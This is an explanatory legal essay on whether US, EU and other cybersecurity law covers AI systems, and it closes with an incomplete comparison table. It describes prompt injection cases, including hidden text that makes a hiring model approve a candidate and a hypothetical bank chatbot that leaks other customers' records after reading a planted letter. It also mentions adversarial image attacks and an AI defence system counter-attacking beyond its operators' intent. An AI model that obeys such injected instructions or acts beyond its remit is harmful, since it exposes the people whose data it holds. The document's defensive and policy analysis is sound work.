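# Do existing cybersecurity laws cover AI systems, or are AI-specific security rules needed?

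## The case for treating AI security as part of cybersecurity law, 2021 to 2023

Cybersecurity law requires organisations to protect their computer systems and data, and holds them accountable when that protection fails. Legislators and regulators wrote much of it before artificial intelligence (AI) came into wide commercial use, and lawyers have since disagreed about whether it covers AI systems as it stands. Some argue that it does, because an AI system is a computer system like any other, and that regulators need only confirm this. Others want specific duties for developers, the organisations that build and train AI models, or for deployers, those that use AI in their own products and work. One such duty would be to guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

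Whether existing cybersecurity law covers AI systems affects what a company must do before anything goes wrong. Suppose an insurer connects a language model to the inbox where customers send their claims. If existing law covers the model, the insurer already has to assess it like any other software with access to customer files, limit what it can reach, and be ready to notify people if it leaks their data. If existing law does not cover it, the insurer may have no duties yet, or may have separate ones under an AI-specific rule. Many companies organise themselves as if AI were separate from cybersecurity. *Reconciling AI and Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), a conference session run by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, started from the position that older security laws do apply to AI systems. Its description warned that AI governance programmes cut off from the security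 team lead to duplicated work, conflicting controls and gaps that regulators and attackers can exploit.

### US cybersecurity law in outline

No single US statute requires most companies to secure their systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) describes a patchwork in which requirements vary by sector and federal and state rules overlap. Statutes and executive orders impose security requirements for health data, financial information, critical infrastructure and software that the federal government buys. For most other businesses, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and does not mention computers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, interprets Section 5 as requiring "reasonable" measures to protect customer information,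 and has brought scores of cases on that basis. Guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps define "reasonable", though it is mostly voluntary for private companies.

Courts have clarified the law much less. A customer harmed by a breach can sue for negligence, for a defective product or for breach of contract, but each claim faces obstacles. The company may have had no duty of care towards that customer, negligence law often excludes purely financial losses, and contracts disclaim warranties. Federal courts also turn away plaintiffs who cannot show an injury that gives them standing. Musser and colleagues concluded that almost no cybersecurity cases reach a decision on the merits, so clear standards have not developed even for ordinary software. They added that the FTC's authority to treat poor security as "unfair" is uncertain. The Computer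 Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, punishes attackers but does little about careless system owners.

Anyone who proposes to extend this law to AI is therefore proposing to extend something with large holes in it.

### Dempsey and Grotto's argument

Jim Dempsey, a lecturer at UC Berkeley's law school, made the best-known case for the existing-law approach, which applies existing security duties to AI through interpretation or guidance. *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey, 2021) summarizes that case for Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. The article is based on a longer working paper that Dempsey wrote with Andrew Grotto of Stanford University and released a week earlier.

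Dempsey and Grotto's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* covers adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to make an AI system misbehave or leak information through its inputs or training data. It leaves out AI systems that fail without an attacker. Its examples include a research team that changed a single pixel per image and reported fooling three image-recognition models on 64% to 72% of the images tested. Another team got malicious files past an AI-based antivirus product by adding strings of text from a popular video game, which the product had learned to classify as harmless. Of the 28 organisations Microsoft surveyed, 25 lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems.

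The argument begins with the fact that AI models are software. Security specialists already classify threats to software by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Dempsey and Grotto classify the known attacks on AI the same way. An attacker who reconstructs a model's training data breaches confidentiality, while one who corrupts that data, or alters an input so that the model misreads it, damages integrity. An operator who can no longer trust a system's outputs may have to switch it off, which makes it unavailable. These effects are similar to those of older hacking, although some of the methods have no close counterpart there.

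They then applied the classification to an existing rule. In 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to publish policies for receiving outside researchers' reports of security flaws. The order defined a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in an information system that a threat could exploit. An AI system is an information system, so the order covers its weaknesses without amendment.

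Dempsey saw a dilemma in whether existing policies should name AI. If they already cover AI, naming it should be unnecessary and may even encourage people to treat it as a separate policy field. But people had treated AI as outside existing law for so long that many would not realise a general rule included it. Dempsey proposed presuming coverage everywhere while, in the short run, also naming AI in existing policies. CISA could state that its order covered AI, and NIST could mention AI in its guidance on the government's software supply chain. The "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program, could include any pre-trained models used in a product. That format would need some adaptation, because it describes software as a tree of components and has no obvious place for training data, which matters a great deal to a model's security.

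Later evidence supports the worry about cybersecurity rules that don't name AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI. It found that 36% had no established channel for receiving reports of flaws, and only 18% mentioned risks particular to AI. These companies should know better than most that AI is software. The study measured company policies, not legal duties, but it suggests that four years of leaving coverage implicit had achieved little.

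### The Stanford and Georgetown report

Dempsey returned to the legal question in the spring of 2023 with *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*. Dempsey (2023) argued against sweeping legislation on the ground that nobody could say what an AI security law would contain or how it would differ from the cybersecurity law already developing. Dempsey instead recommended that agencies with authority over cybersecurity explain how AI fits the rules they enforce. The FTC, the Department of Justice and New York's financial regulator had already explained how biased AI systems could break anti-discrimination laws, and Dempsey wanted them to do the same for security.

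The article drew on the report by Musser and colleagues, which came out of a workshop that Georgetown and Stanford research centres held in July 2022. Participants came from industry, universities, law and government, and the report's 17 authors included Dempsey and people from Microsoft, NVIDIA and CISA. At the workshop, Dempsey asked whether anyone doubted that AI systems in real use were vulnerable to attack. No one from industry or government did. But some said that digital systems had so many other weaknesses that AI was "not yet an attack vector of choice".

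Most of the recommendations follow from the classification argument. The report recommended that organisations handle AI flaws through their existing risk management, and try existing processes for numbering, scoring and disclosing flaws before inventing new ones. It also recommended that they share information about attacks, which they rarely did. Parts of the CFAA may not cover many adversarial attacks, because these need no unauthorised access. A person who shows a misleading image to a public service, for example, may have every right to use the service. The report still advised Congress not to amend the CFAA, because a new crime of "AI hacking" could easily cover legitimate conduct, and other laws probably cover the malicious cases.

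This case against legislation is mainly about timing. The participants thought their understanding of the law was too immature to tell whether it needed major changes, which supports waiting but does not show that existing law is enough. The 17 names also carry less weight than they might seem to, because the report states that individual authors do not necessarily endorse each recommendation. And the report recommended that agencies provide "concrete guidance on minimum security standards for AI", which is AI-specific content issued under existing authority. Its disagreement with people who want an AI-specific security duty (a legal obligation written for AI systems or their developers) is therefore partly about who should write the rule and whether it should be binding.

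The report itself recorded a weakness in choosing agencies as the remedy. A 2019 executive order had told federal agencies to document what authority they might have over AI, but many declined to respond or gave very superficial answers. Agencies have done more since. Lawyers who follow them, such as Skeath and Cooper-Ponte in *Updating Cybersecurity Fundamentals for the Frontier AI Era*, find that many of the new expectations build on established security practice.

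The report also acknowledged that AI flaws differ from ordinary ones in important ways. Programmers can usually fix a conventional bug by finding and rewriting the faulty code, but an AI flaw generally arises from the interaction of training data and training method, so developers can seldom predict it before they have trained the model. Removing it may require retraining, which is expensive, can make the model worse at its normal work, and is sometimes not feasible. If a company updates a model continually, a flaw may come and go between versions. It can also be unclear what counts as a flaw, since a person who wears sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera may be attacking the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun.

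For these reasons, several participants thought AI vulnerabilities might resemble algorithmic bias more than software bugs. Bias also comes from poor data and design choices, with no single faulty line of code to correct. Dempsey repeated the comparison in Lawfare. The comparison fits awkwardly with the claim that AI security is a subset of cybersecurity, but it suits the legal strategy, because bias was the area where agencies had already extended existing law to AI.

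The workshop judged the differences too small to justify separate processes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* instead proposed a specialised reporting system, with fuller documentation of models and an independent panel to adjudicate disputes. The panel would help when a researcher and a developer cannot agree whether some behaviour is a flaw, because a process that begins only after everyone accepts that there is a flaw would stall.

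### Prompt injection and SQL injection

The spread of language models has since provided a harder test of the premise that AI flaws are ordinary flaws. SQL injection, for comparison, is about as ordinary as a security flaw gets. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname, and builds its command to the database, written in the language SQL, by pasting in whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types a surname followed by a further command may get the database to run that command too, and so read or alter everything in it. A parameterised query prevents this by fixing the command in advance and sending the surname separately as a value, so the database never treats what the visitor types as a command.

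Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection. An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Two years earlier, the NCSC had suggested that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

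David C argued that the fix for databases does not carry over to language models. A database processes commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the line between them. A language model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which part is data, train the model to give priority to the real instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C proposed thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw, which programmers can repair, in which a program with high privileges acts on an outsider's behalf.

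In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft dated July 2026, Rescorla reviewed a large literature of proposed defences and attacks that broke them, and concluded that no robust defence was known. Rescorla also saw reasons to think that one may be infeasible with current designs, but cited the NCSC for this, so the two sources should not count as independent on that point. Neither offers a proof. David C wrote of "a good chance" that no complete fix will come, and a different kind of model might make one possible.

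The more promising work assumes that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and limits what the model can then do. David C recommended, for example, that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A model that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not use. Rescorla called this kind of defence a partial solution at best. It can stop a hijacked assistant from sending out a user's files, but it cannot stop a hidden instruction from producing a favourable review, because the user asked the model to write a review.

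Prompt injection differs in kind from SQL injection because engineers cannot remove it, which is the difference that matters most to them. That does not make Dempsey and Grotto wrong. They claimed that machine-learning weaknesses belong to cybersecurity, and they acknowledged in 2021, before prompt injection had a name, that many of these weaknesses had no known fix. Prompt injection plainly belongs to cybersecurity, since it lets an outsider read or change things that the owner meant to protect. The lack of a fix is a bigger problem for any legal duty that assumes one exists.

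### Patching and managing risk

Several existing duties assume that flaws can be fixed. As Dempsey and Grotto read the FTC's cases, a business must promptly install the patches its suppliers issue and must have a process for acting on reports of flaws in its own products. For the second duty, they cited the FTC's complaints against the phone maker HTC America and the camera maker TRENDnet. Every deployer of a language model has had public notice of prompt injection, and none can eliminate it, so either all of them are breaking the law or the second duty requires something less than removing every reported flaw.

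Buyers often require suppliers to patch all known vulnerabilities, and Dempsey and Grotto noted that people commonly take this to mean every flaw numbered in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) examined what would happen if machine-learning flaws received such numbers. A particular model usually has an owner who can take responsibility for it, but a weakness in a widely used method has no owner. A supplier could therefore fulfil the contract by patching every numbered flaw and still leave the language model as open to prompt injection as before.

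Disclosure customs have the same problem. Researchers normally delay publishing a flaw so that the developer can fix it first, but the delay achieves little when no fix exists. Schneier (2026), a security technologist, agreed with Microsoft in September that the time available to patch conventional software has shrunk to "immediately", since AI tools can now work out an attack from the patch itself. A very short legal deadline for patching could be reasonable for that software and still do nothing about prompt injection.

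A duty to manage risk fits better, and the existing duty to provide "reasonable" security is roughly that. A regulator could ask whether a deployer knew about prompt injection, restricted the tools its model could use, kept logs and watched for failed attempts, all of which David C recommended. It could also ask whether the company should have used a language model for the task at all. David C wrote that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and Dempsey and Grotto made a similar point about vulnerable models in 2021. In some settings this duty is stricter than a duty to patch, because a company cannot meet it by installing an update.

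Section 5's ban on deception may reach further. Musser and colleagues suggested that the FTC could charge an AI company with deception if foreseeable flaws undermined its claims about its model's robustness. David C warned buyers to beware of any product said to "stop" prompt injection. A vendor that makes such a promise exposes itself to a fairly conventional FTC deception case.

The risk-based duty is vague. Courts have decided few cases, so the insurer with the claims inbox cannot look up how much remaining risk is acceptable. This vagueness seems a better argument for written AI standards than the newness of AI, although an agency could issue such standards under its existing powers.

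Defenders of existing law also reply that attackers mostly do not need exotic methods. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in September 2025 that securing AI looked no different from securing other business software. In one case it described, hackers stole login tokens for Salesloft Drift, a widely used AI agent, in an attack that began in a code repository. In another, researchers found job applicants' chats with a McDonald's hiring bot exposed because the administrator's password was still "123456", which can be judged unreasonable without any knowledge of machine learning. Other researchers found hundreds of misconfigured servers of a type that links AI models to data. These three incidents do not show how common such failures are, and they date from a time when fewer companies had given AI agents access to their email and files. Still, the reply fits well with the NCSC's advice,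 because the harm from a successful prompt injection depends largely on what the model can access, and controlling access is one of the oldest parts of security practice.

Dempsey now directs the IAPP's Cybersecurity Law Center and was a featured speaker at IAPP's *Cybersecurity Law in the Age of AI* (2026), an October workshop. According to its programme, AI "compounds the challenge" of a field already crowded with overlapping duties. The programme did not address whether AI flaws differ in kind. Much of the AI material concerned contracts, including how companies buying AI can examine a developer's security practices and what to expect when negotiating over them.

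## How US agencies applied existing security rules to AI, 2023 to mid-2026

Dempsey had asked agencies to explain how AI fits the security rules they already enforce. New York's financial regulator came closest to doing so. The FTC, which covers far more companies, did less. CISA and NIST wrote a lot of guidance, but it is voluntary for private companies.

### The FTC's unfairness test

When Congress passed the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1914, it deliberately did not list forbidden practices. A Senate committee had considered a list but decided that businesses could always invent more, as the Third Circuit recounted in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Supporters of applying existing law to AI make much the same argument.

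Congress later narrowed the word "unfair". Under the current text of Section 5, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The words "likely to cause" mean that the FTC need not wait for a breach.

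In its first data-security cases, the FTC relied on the ban on deception and accused companies of breaking promises in their privacy policies. From 2005 it also argued that unreasonable security was unfair regardless of what a company had promised. By 2017 it had brought more than sixty data-security cases, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group (CDT 2017). Nearly all of the companies settled.

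The hotel company Wyndham challenged the FTC's authority over data security in court. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken the card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text, and that one hotel used "micros", the name of the software's maker, as both the user name and the password for remote access. In 2015 the appeals court held that the FTC may treat poor cybersecurity as unfair. It also rejected Wyndham's argument that it should have had notice of the specific practices required, as Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham* reported. A company that deploys a language model would therefore have trouble defending itself by arguing that the FTC has no rule on prompt injection.

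Three years later another appeals court limited what the FTC can do after it finds a violation. The FTC had ordered LabMD, a medical testing company, to replace its security programme with a reasonable one. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security was unfair, which avoided a conflict with the Wyndham ruling, as TeachPrivacy noted. But the court threw out the order because it prohibited nothing specific and held LabMD to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness", according to Justia's summary of *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018).

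Section 5 generally provides no fine for a first offence, so the FTC obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. After LabMD, an order to make a chatbot "reasonably robust" against prompt injection would probably fail. An order forbidding the company to give the chatbot access to other customers' files would have a much better chance, because a court could tell whether the company had obeyed.

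The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned false advertising, privacy and bias. Perhaps the closest to a security case came in December 2024, when the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that a photo or video could not fool its product. The FTC treated this claim about resistance to an adversarial attack as ordinary deception. The case offers little guidance to a company that makes no such claims and wants to know how much security its AI system needs.

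### A chatbot that leaks customer records

Suppose a bank chartered by New York State gives its chatbot access to the customer database to answer questions about accounts. A customer with an ordinary account uploads a letter disputing a charge. The letter contains hidden instructions to look up other customers and include their names, Social Security numbers and account numbers in the reply, and the chatbot follows them.

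The FTC cannot act against the bank, because Congress excluded banks from its authority under Section 5. But bank regulators enforce the same three-part test, which the Federal Reserve sets out in its procedures for state-chartered banks. The first two conditions look easy to meet, because stolen account and Social Security numbers lead to fraud, and customers had no say in what the chatbot could read.

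The third condition compares the harm with the benefit of the practice that caused it, which here is open access to the whole database. The bank could argue that the chatbot is useful and that nobody knows how to make it immune to prompt injection. A regulator could answer that immunity was not necessary, because the bank could have limited each conversation to the logged-in customer's records without making the chatbot much less useful.

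The FTC's Safeguards Rule does not apply to the bank either, because it covers financial companies that are not banks, such as mortgage lenders and tax preparers. If a mortgage lender ran the same chatbot, the rule would require a written security programme and limits on access to customer information. The lender would also have to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone had obtained the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers. Banks follow parallel guidelines from their own regulators. They must also report within 36 hours any incident that materially disrupts their services or is reasonably likely to, but a chatbot that leaks records without disrupting services might not trigger that requirement.

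New York's rules are more detailed. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks, insurers and other companies licensed under state financial law, has a cybersecurity regulation known as Part 500. The *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) defines a cybersecurity event as any attempt to gain unauthorised access to an information system, or to disrupt or "misuse" it. "Misuse" covers the person who uploaded the letter, who might fall outside the CFAA because they were entitled to use the chatbot.

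The bank must report an event to DFS only if it also counts as a cybersecurity incident. An event qualifies, for example, if the bank has to notify another government body, and New York's general breach law requires companies to tell the attorney general about leaks of this kind. The bank then has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred to report it to DFS. The same deadline applies if the leak happened at an outside company that runs the chatbot. If the chatbot had revealed only first names and branch locations, the bank might have had nothing to report.

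Part 500 applies less clearly to what the bank should have done beforehand. It requires the bank to limit "user access privileges" to what a user's job requires, but it defines an authorised user as an employee, contractor, agent or other person, and a chatbot is legally none of these. A regulator could still rely on the bank's broader duties to assess risks and protect customer information, so the bank would be unlikely to avoid liability. A sentence of guidance could resolve the ambiguity by stating that access limits also apply to software.

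### New York's guidance

When DFS amended its Part 500 regulation in 2023, it declined to add a separate AI section and said that companies should account for AI in their existing risk assessments, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). In October 2024, DFS issued a guidance letter that it said imposed no new requirements.

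Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter on Cybersecurity* (2024) summarises the letter, in which DFS identified four risks. Two come from attackers who use AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice or to search for flaws faster. The other two come from a company's own use of AI, which can expose large collections of personal data and make the company depend on vendors who may suffer a breach. Under the existing controls, DFS said, companies should include AI in their risk assessments and incident plans, ask how vendors protect themselves, and watch for unusual activity from their AI applications. According to the summary, DFS still described access controls in terms of users and their jobs.

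In May 2026 DFS issued two more letters in response to frontier models that can find and exploit software flaws much faster than before. It urged companies to consider patching more quickly, testing AI-generated code with human oversight, and mapping the outside software they depend on. Sidley matched each recommendation to a section of Part 500 that was already in force.

The method works because Part 500 requires a company to revise its risk assessment whenever a change in technology materially alters its risk, and to base its security programme on that assessment. A new technology can therefore increase a company's duties without any amendment to the regulation. DFS has also cited earlier guidance letters in settlements with companies it accused of violations, so ignoring one is risky. The 2024 letter also asked for data inventories, which Mayer Brown considered a step beyond the regulation.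 "No new requirements" is accurate in legal form, but companies have good reason to treat the letters as requirements.

This is the best evidence that Dempsey's approach can work, but it is limited. Most of the 2026 advice concerns attackers who use AI rather than attacks on a company's own AI, and few other industries have a regulation as detailed as Part 500 to build on.

In *No new acronyms required*, an opinion piece for IAPP, Clearwater argued that existing cybersecurity duties already extend to AI models' interfaces and data supplies, and that companies should add prompt injection to their security programmes. Clearwater also expected responsibility to move towards deployers, because policymakers wanted to keep model builders moving fast. In the chatbot example, responsibility has already moved towards the bank, which answers to its regulators, while the developer of the underlying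 model answers mainly to the bank under whatever contract they have signed.

### CISA and "secure by design"

CISA instead wanted software makers, not their customers, to carry the main burden of making products secure, a principle known as "secure by design." Lai and Spring applied it to AI in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA in August 2023. Like Dempsey and Grotto, they started from the premise that AI is software. They concluded that its makers should follow the practices expected of any software maker, such as assigning public identifiers to flaws and supplying software bills of materials. Spring also co-wrote the Stanford and Georgetown report.

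Lai and Spring accepted that some problems would remain after developers had done all this. An image altered to fool a car's vision system, for example, differs in practice from the malformed inputs that programmers usually guard against. They argued that such problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break into the underlying software can change the model's output anyway. That order of priorities was sensible in 2023, but prompt injection weakens the case for it, because sending a bank's chatbot a letter containing malicious instructions is easier than breaking into the bank's servers.

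In October 2023 CISA and 13 other governments updated their secure-by-design principles and said the principles also apply to makers of AI systems and models, according to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023). A month later CISA (2023) and the UK's NCSC published guidelines for developing AI securely, which 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed.

CISA also asked for public comments. In its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, called the Secure by Design principles a workable foundation for traditional software but said that AI raises security issues they do not cover. For example, thieves who copy an advanced model can strip out its safeguards fairly easily, and an AI system used for cyber defence may counter-attack in ways its operators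 never intended. The institute also thought it unclear whether existing law would hold developers liable when someone used their model to attack critical infrastructure.

The institute went well beyond guidance, proposing that developers register large training runs, and pass an independent audit and obtain a licence before deploying potentially dangerous systems. It also wanted developers to accept strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness, when their systems facilitate or cause harm. Some of these proposals concern what people do with AI more than whether the AI itself is secure. But the institute had found a real gap, because existing duties to protect customer data do little about a stolen model that contains no customer data.

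More recent expert opinion also supports part of its case. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, and concluded that older cybersecurity practices alone cannot fully deal with the threats around frontier AI. Several authors disclosed that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, so RAND had the paper independently reviewed. The paper's conclusion is also compatible with CISA's, because Lai and Spring had called existing practices a foundation to build on.

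The larger weakness is that CISA's principles are voluntary. CISA can issue binding directives to federal agencies, but it has no general power to tell an AI developer how to build a model. The government can get some of the same effect by setting conditions on the software it buys. Spring (2024) presented a plan to add NIST's secure-development practices for generative AI to a form on which suppliers vouched for the software they sold to the government. But in January 2026, the White House budget office ended the government-wide requirement to collect that form and let each agency decide whether to do so.

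### NIST's overlays and profile

NIST has kept its general security documents and added AI material to them. Its main catalogue lists hundreds of security measures, called controls, from which federal agencies must choose. An overlay adapts that list to a particular technology. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI systems. An overlay could, for instance, specify how a control that limits access applies to an agent, which is the detail missing from Part 500. NIST released an early outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026.

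The Cyber AI Profile applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Many private companies use the framework to organise their security work. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller draft for 2026.

Both projects add AI-specific content to an old structure, but they are slow. In 2021, Dempsey and Grotto asked NIST to mention AI in its guidance, and the profile took more than four years to reach a preliminary draft.

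Voluntary standards such as the profile can still have indirect legal force. When DFS sets a penalty under Part 500, for example, it must consider how far the company's policies match nationally recognised frameworks such as NIST's. A bank that followed NIST's AI guidance could cite this when DFS considers a penalty for a leak.

### Federal policy from 2023 to June 2026

For a little over a year, the federal government imposed an AI-specific security duty on some developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results and report on their cybersecurity protections (Jessani, Togawa Mercer and Ferraro, 2025, *Cybersecurity in the Age of AI*), including how they protected model weights. The order set no minimum level of protection. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the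 reports regular but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused on innovation and infrastructure but kept some of the earlier thinking on security. It recommended that AI used in homeland security be "secure by design", that companies share information about AI threats through a dedicated centre, and that agencies include AI in their incident response plans. Jessani and colleagues also noted that federal agencies had been applying existing laws to AI and cybersecurity for several years. Besides the FTC Act, these included the False Claims Act, which the government can use against contractors that misrepresent their security.

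The administration changed its position somewhat in 2026 in response to models that could find and exploit software flaws by themselves. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, described the change in an interview, *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* (Tews, 2026). A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to test highly capable models before release, with participation voluntary. The order that President Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days. It left the National Security Agency to define which models were covered, through a classified process, and relied on CISA to direct agencies to patch their systems.

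Frazier pointed out that the order did not specify whether it meant calendar days or business days, and that CISA had lost staff it had yet to replace. Frazier also questioned how voluntary the testing would remain once a president could publicly praise the companies that took part and criticise those that refused. That pressure might work, but companies would have no clear standard to meet and no ruling to appeal. The order mainly responded to the use of AI in attacks, and it included no instructions for securing the bank's chatbot.

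### Researchers who test AI systems

Existing law can also hinder AI security. Red-teaming means attacking a system with good intent to find its weaknesses, so a researcher testing a bank's chatbot would have to do much the same thing as a thief. The researcher might then face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which lets victims of unauthorised access sue, and under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans people from bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software.

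Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years, has long exempted good-faith research into security flaws. Neither protection clearly covers testing whether a model is biased or can be made to produce dangerous instructions, because these may not be security flaws.

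In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption to cover research into bias in generative AI, and supporters asked to widen it to other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register thought the research was important but did not think section 1201 was preventing it. Researchers mostly feared that AI companies would suspend their accounts or enforce their terms of service, and an exemption from copyright law would not stop companies from doing either. The Register was also not persuaded that common methods, such as writing a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, amount to bypassing a digital lock. The Register suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

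The reasoning is fairly convincing as a reading of section 1201 and may reassure researchers who only write prompts, but it left them dependent on the companies they test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) had proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Such a promise is a safe harbor, a rule that shields people from liability if they meet stated conditions. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard version. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, which removes the main basis for a CFAA claim by those companies.

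The safe harbor is a private promise, so it binds only the companies that make it. If the bank adopted it but the developer of its chatbot's model did not, the developer could still close the researcher's account. The next set of exemptions from section 1201 is due in October 2027.

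## Laws and codes written for AI security, 2024 to 2026

Legislators have written several AI security laws since 2023, when Dempsey argued that nobody could say what such a law would contain. The European Union imposes binding duties on companies that sell AI systems and on developers of the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois make large developers publish their own security practices and follow them. The UK chose a voluntary code, and China added AI to its general Cybersecurity Law.

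### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 15 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. The company that puts such a system on the market must make it resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", the company must take measures against attacks specific to AI, including corrupting the training data (data poisoning), tampering with pre-trained components, and feeding the model inputs designed to make it err.

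Article 15 goes further than most data-security law because a company can break it without leaking anyone's data. But it sets no particular level of protection, so it is about as vague as the American duty to provide "reasonable" security. The EU has left the detail to a technical standard. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported that the standard was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and that Europe's standards bodies hoped to finish it by the end of the year. They reasoned that any adequate standard for AI systems that can use outside tools must address limits on the system's privileges, and that software outside the model should enforce those limits. The NCSC recommended much the same to protect against prompt injection.

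Article 15 of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect six days earlier delayed it, according to the National Law Review. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Nobody has yet had to comply with Article 15, so there is no record of how well it works.

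Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Its preamble mentions securing model weights as one way to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

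A code of practice from July 2025 adds some detail to Article 55. Developers that sign it must specify which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and criminal groups, and adopt measures such as encrypting stored weights and restricting access to them. Signing is optional, but developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 in some other way.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

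The EU also adopted the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) in 2024, which covers the security of hardware and software products whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must assess security risks, supply updates, keep a software bill of materials and sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

Read literally, that phrase could keep many products built on language models off the market, because prompt injection has no known fix. The CRA softens the requirement by tying it to the manufacturer's risk assessment. A manufacturer could argue that it has restricted the model so tightly that an attacker gains nothing useful, but no regulator has yet ruled on that argument.

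Some lawyers doubt that language models can meet European security duties at all. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) argues that companies using language models to design or run security infrastructure risk breaching good practice and the law, because the models have inherent weaknesses and their decisions are hard to trace. Part of the evidence is a set of studies from 2022 and 2023 that found AI coding tools poor at anything but simple programming. That finding is no longer true, but the argument about traceability does not depend on it.

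A high-risk AI system can fall under both the AI Act and the CRA. If it meets the CRA's requirements, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, provided the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. According to the CRA's preamble, manufacturers of such systems should consider data poisoning and other adversarial attacks in their risk assessments. A general cybersecurity law therefore includes the AI-specific content, which is close to Dempsey's proposal to name AI in existing rules.

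### One hiring program under four sets of duties

Suppose a company sells a program that employers install on their own computers to rank job applications. The program runs on a language model from another developer. Several duties apply to it at once, and they fall on different companies:

| Law | Who has the duty | Main security duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The employer, and the seller if it handles applicants' data for the employer | Protect personal data in proportion to the risk | May 2018 |
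| AI Act, Article 55 | The model's developer, if the model has systemic risk | Protect the model and its infrastructure | 2 August 2025 |
| CRA, reporting rules | The seller | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
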